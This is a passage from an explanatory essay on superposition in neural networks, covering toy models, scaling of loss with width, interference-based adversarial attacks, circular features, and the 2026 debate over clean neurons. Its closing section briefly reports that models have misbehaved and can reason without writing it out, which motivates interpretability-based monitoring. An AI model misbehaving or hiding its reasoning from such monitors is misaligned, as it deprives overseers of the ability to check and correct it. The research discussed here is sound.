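| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | five features |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | eight features |
| 0.04 or less | 0 | 5 | each feature on a pair of neurons |

In the second row, the three most important features have their own neurons and the next three share two neurons through a kind of binary code. The following hand-picked weights have the same arrangement:

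$$W_a = (1,\ 1), \quad W_b = (1,\ -1), \quad W_c = (-1,\ 1).$$

When one feature is active at 1, the hidden ReLU turns these columns into the activations $(1, 1)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The decoder's dot products for feature $b$ are 1, 1 and $-1$, so output $a$ receives as much as output $b$. A bias of $-1$ on output $a$ removes this interference and reduces the value that feature $a$ produces for itself from 2 to the correct 1. The first neuron fires for both $a$ and $b$, so only the second neuron distinguishes them.

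At this sparsity, three of the five neurons are clean even though the layer stores six features. Finding mostly clean neurons would therefore not rule out superposition.

### What the loss of wider models suggests

In toy models that represent all their features, the error from interference falls roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* compared this prediction with open language models of different widths. Excluding the part of the loss that greater width can't remove, the loss fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of the reducible loss, compared with 50% if it fell exactly as $1/m$.

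The toy model predicted this result, and the fit is close, but an exponent near 1 doesn't identify its cause. Wider language models usually also have more layers and parameters, and several other theories produce power laws.

The features in that comparison are tokens, the words and word pieces that a model can output. Their directions have to overlap when a model has more tokens than dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 model, for example, has 50,257 tokens and a width of 768. This overlap is a simple kind of superposition, but it doesn't show that the model stores more abstract properties, such as sarcasm or a legal argument, in the same way.

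### Interference as a target for attacks

Superposition offers an obvious way to construct adversarial examples. In a model without superposition, only feature 1 affects output 1. Superposition gives many other features small weights to output 1, so an attacker can change all of those features slightly in whichever direction does the most damage.

In the toy model, the best attack on output $i$ changes the input in proportion to row $i$ of $W^TW$. If the columns of $W$ have length one, the squared length of that row is $1/D_i$, so for an input change of fixed size, the squared change in the output before the bias and ReLU is proportional to $1/D_i$. This squared change is twice as large for a feature in an antipodal pair as for a feature with its own dimension, and eight times as large when there are eight features per dimension.

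Elhage and colleagues tested attacks of this form that were up to a tenth as long as the average input. They had first tried to find attacks by gradient descent, but when features are very rare, the outputs are nearly always zero, so the gradient is of little use. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable, and their vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required large attacks, 80% as long as the input.

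*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* found that superposition was enough to make controlled synthetic networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that the arrangement of the features predicted which attacks would work. Similar patterns appeared in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

These experiments show that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but not how much of the vulnerability of ordinary image classifiers comes from it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that other explanations are also convincing. Measuring superposition's share would require removing it from a realistic network without changing what else the network has learned, which nobody knows how to do.

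### Features that need more than one direction

In the toy model, every feature has one direction by construction. Engels and colleagues showed that some features in language models need more than one. They found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Changing the position on such circles while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions like "What is two days after Monday?" affected the answers, so the models use the circle for this task.

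The result counts against the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis but is less of a problem for linear readouts, since two of them, one for the cosine and one for the sine, give the position on the circle. The months also form a circle in the bag-of-words model, so the case for the language models is convincing because of the interventions, not the circular shape alone.

Networks also encode quantities along curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in fixed-width text. The model counts the characters in the current line, and as the count grows, the activation moves along a curve in a few dimensions.

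A curve can be more useful than a line because it lets a linear readout pick out a value in the middle of a range. If a count $x$ moves $h$ along one direction, every linear readout of $h$ either rises or falls steadily as $x$ grows, so a single ReLU can detect "at least 40" but not "about 40". If the counts lie along an arc of a circle, a readout that points towards the position of 40 is largest there and falls off on both sides. The activation then clearly represents the count, but no single direction is a good candidate for "the direction of the feature" in the toy model's sense.

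*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) makes a broader objection. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do a different task at each of four lengths. This contradicts the idea that scaling a direction changes only the strength of one feature. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward its own task, but their sum steered it toward a third, unrelated task. This contradicts the idea that features combine by addition.

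Even one ReLU layer can respond differently to different lengths of the same vector. Suppose that adding $\alpha u$ to the activation produces the outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2\alpha - 1)$. The first output is larger at $\alpha = 0.5$, where the two are 0.5 and 0, but the second is larger at $\alpha = 2$, where they are 2 and 3. A deep network has many such layers. Hewitt's experiments show that a vector can steer a model reliably without being the direction of the feature it seems to control. They don't show that ordinary text produces activations that work this way, because the vectors were trained to produce exactly this effect. Hewitt accepts that linear probes and steering often work well, but objects to treating linearity as a foundation.

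### The dispute over neurons

In late 2026 several researchers challenged the observations about polysemantic neurons that had motivated the toy model. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Earlier work had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but in the new version 99 to 100% were easy to interpret.

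This result weakens one of the four observations from 2022. In the toy model, mixing depends on how many features there are, how rare and important they are, and how many neurons the network has. None of these obviously changed. Rare features and a shortage of neurons therefore no longer look sufficient to explain the mixed neurons in the later layers, though the result isn't a clean refutation because a better architecture may learn different features.

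Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories rather than packing unrelated things together, so a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car. The standard toy model can't easily reproduce this because its loss ignores similarity between features. It penalizes mistaking one kind of car for another as much as mistaking a car for a cat. An image classifier can often treat two similar cars alike in most of its later computation, so merging them saves room with little harm.

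For language models, Cammarata counts each sign of a neuron's activation separately and calls it a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. These numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence. Someone who saw only the final examples might call the neuron polysemantic, but Cammarata considers this a single job that expanded.

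Counting poles separately also hides the simplest kind of superposition, in which one neuron stores an antipodal pair of features. The positive pole responds only to feature 1 and the negative pole only to feature 2, so both poles are clean even though the neuron stores two features in one dimension. A neuron with clean poles can therefore store up to two features.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it adds "John", because the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automatic description of the neuron's activations didn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated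 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The distinction between reading and writing directions applies here again, since a neuron reads through its input weights, which determine when it fires, and writes through its output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. The older evidence for polysemanticity came mostly from the inputs. But the new figure covers only concepts that a neuron contributes at the same time, so it doesn't show whether the neuron has one meaning overall. Changing a fact also usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented something related to that fact.

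Neurons are useful in practice too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that steering models with selected neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### How sparse are the neurons?

Before the autumn dispute, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the latents of sparse autoencoders. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, measured sparsity in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest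 92.2% of the activations in the chosen blocks to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

A neuron that is rarely active may still represent several unrelated features. In the last row of the table for the hidden-ReLU model, each of the ten features uses a different pair of the five neurons, so each neuron responds to four features. If each feature is active 2% of the time, each neuron is active on only about 7.8% of inputs, and about 92.2% of activations are zero.

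Other tests in the paper address meaning more directly. Tigges and colleagues traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, and found that most neurons had either one causally important role or one that clearly dominated. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

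The choice of model matters here because Elhage and colleagues had predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition. Superposition uses neurons that would otherwise be idle most of the time, and a mixture-of-experts model already avoids that idle time by skipping whole blocks. If the superposition account is right, we should therefore expect clean neurons in such a model. However, Cammarata found roughly similar results in dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

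inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens into blocks. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, and the test doesn't measure whether a neuron has one meaning, so Cammarata's 90% figure still needs an independent check.

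Other critics doubted the essay's broader optimism. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Both objections can be right even if most neurons have one main function, because knowing what each of a million parts does isn't enough to explain how they work together.

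### What clean neurons imply for the toy model

If nearly all MLP neurons turned out to be clean, this would count against the hidden-ReLU variant as a model of MLP layers, at least if those layers handle rare features and have too few neurons to give each feature its own. It would not count against the main toy model, because that model's hidden layer resembles the residual stream and has no privileged basis, and so no neurons.

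Clean neurons would even supply what the toy model has to imagine. When an MLP layer writes to the residual stream, each neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector. The layer's total contribution is

$$a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots + a_n w_n,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is its output vector. This is the toy model's encoder, with neurons as the features and the residual stream as the hidden activation. In the largest Gemma 3 model, each MLP layer has 21,504 neurons and the residual stream has 5,376 dimensions, so a single layer writes four vectors for every dimension. The model has 62 such layers. If the neurons have distinct meanings, their output vectors have to overlap.

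Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, makes a similar division, expecting networks near their full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do, and that superposition everywhere would create so much interference that the work of correcting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She also points out that VPD, a method that splits a network's parameters into subcomponents, found fewer active MLP subcomponents than there are neurons. Apart from the VPD count, her case rests on argument rather than measurement.

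The comparison with the toy encoder is also limited because the toy decoder has to rebuild every feature, while the later layers of a language model don't have to recover every earlier neuron and may not be able to. If about 21.5% of a layer's neurons matter on each token, the formula of Guo and colleagues, $m^* \approx np\ln(1/p)$, gives a width of about 7,100 for representing all 21,504 neurons, more than the residual stream's 5,376 dimensions. The residual stream also has to carry the output of all the other layers. The formula assumes much rarer features, so the estimate is rough, but it suggests that later layers read combinations of neurons, or only the strongest ones. The features in the residual stream may therefore be fewer and coarser than the neurons that write to it.

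The toy model's most secure contribution to the study of trained networks is showing that a layer can hold more recoverable features than it has dimensions. Researchers have to measure separately how far a particular layer does this, and the answer may differ between the MLP neurons and the residual stream of the same model.

### The search for a complete account

Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature of a network because a complete list would allow claims about everything the network can do. For instance, to show that a model never deliberately deceives anyone, researchers would need to account for all its features, since finding some that are unrelated to deception isn't enough. They called any method that yields the full list a solution to superposition.

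Two of the largest interpretability teams have since moved away from that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact.

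According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have been more tractable. Urgency is also part of the reason for the shift towards these tools, since models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now, and newer ones can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic uses the tools in its monitoring, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a tool can be useful even if nobody knows how many features an activation contains or which direction belongs to each, so we can't infer from its success whether the toy model describes that activation correctly.
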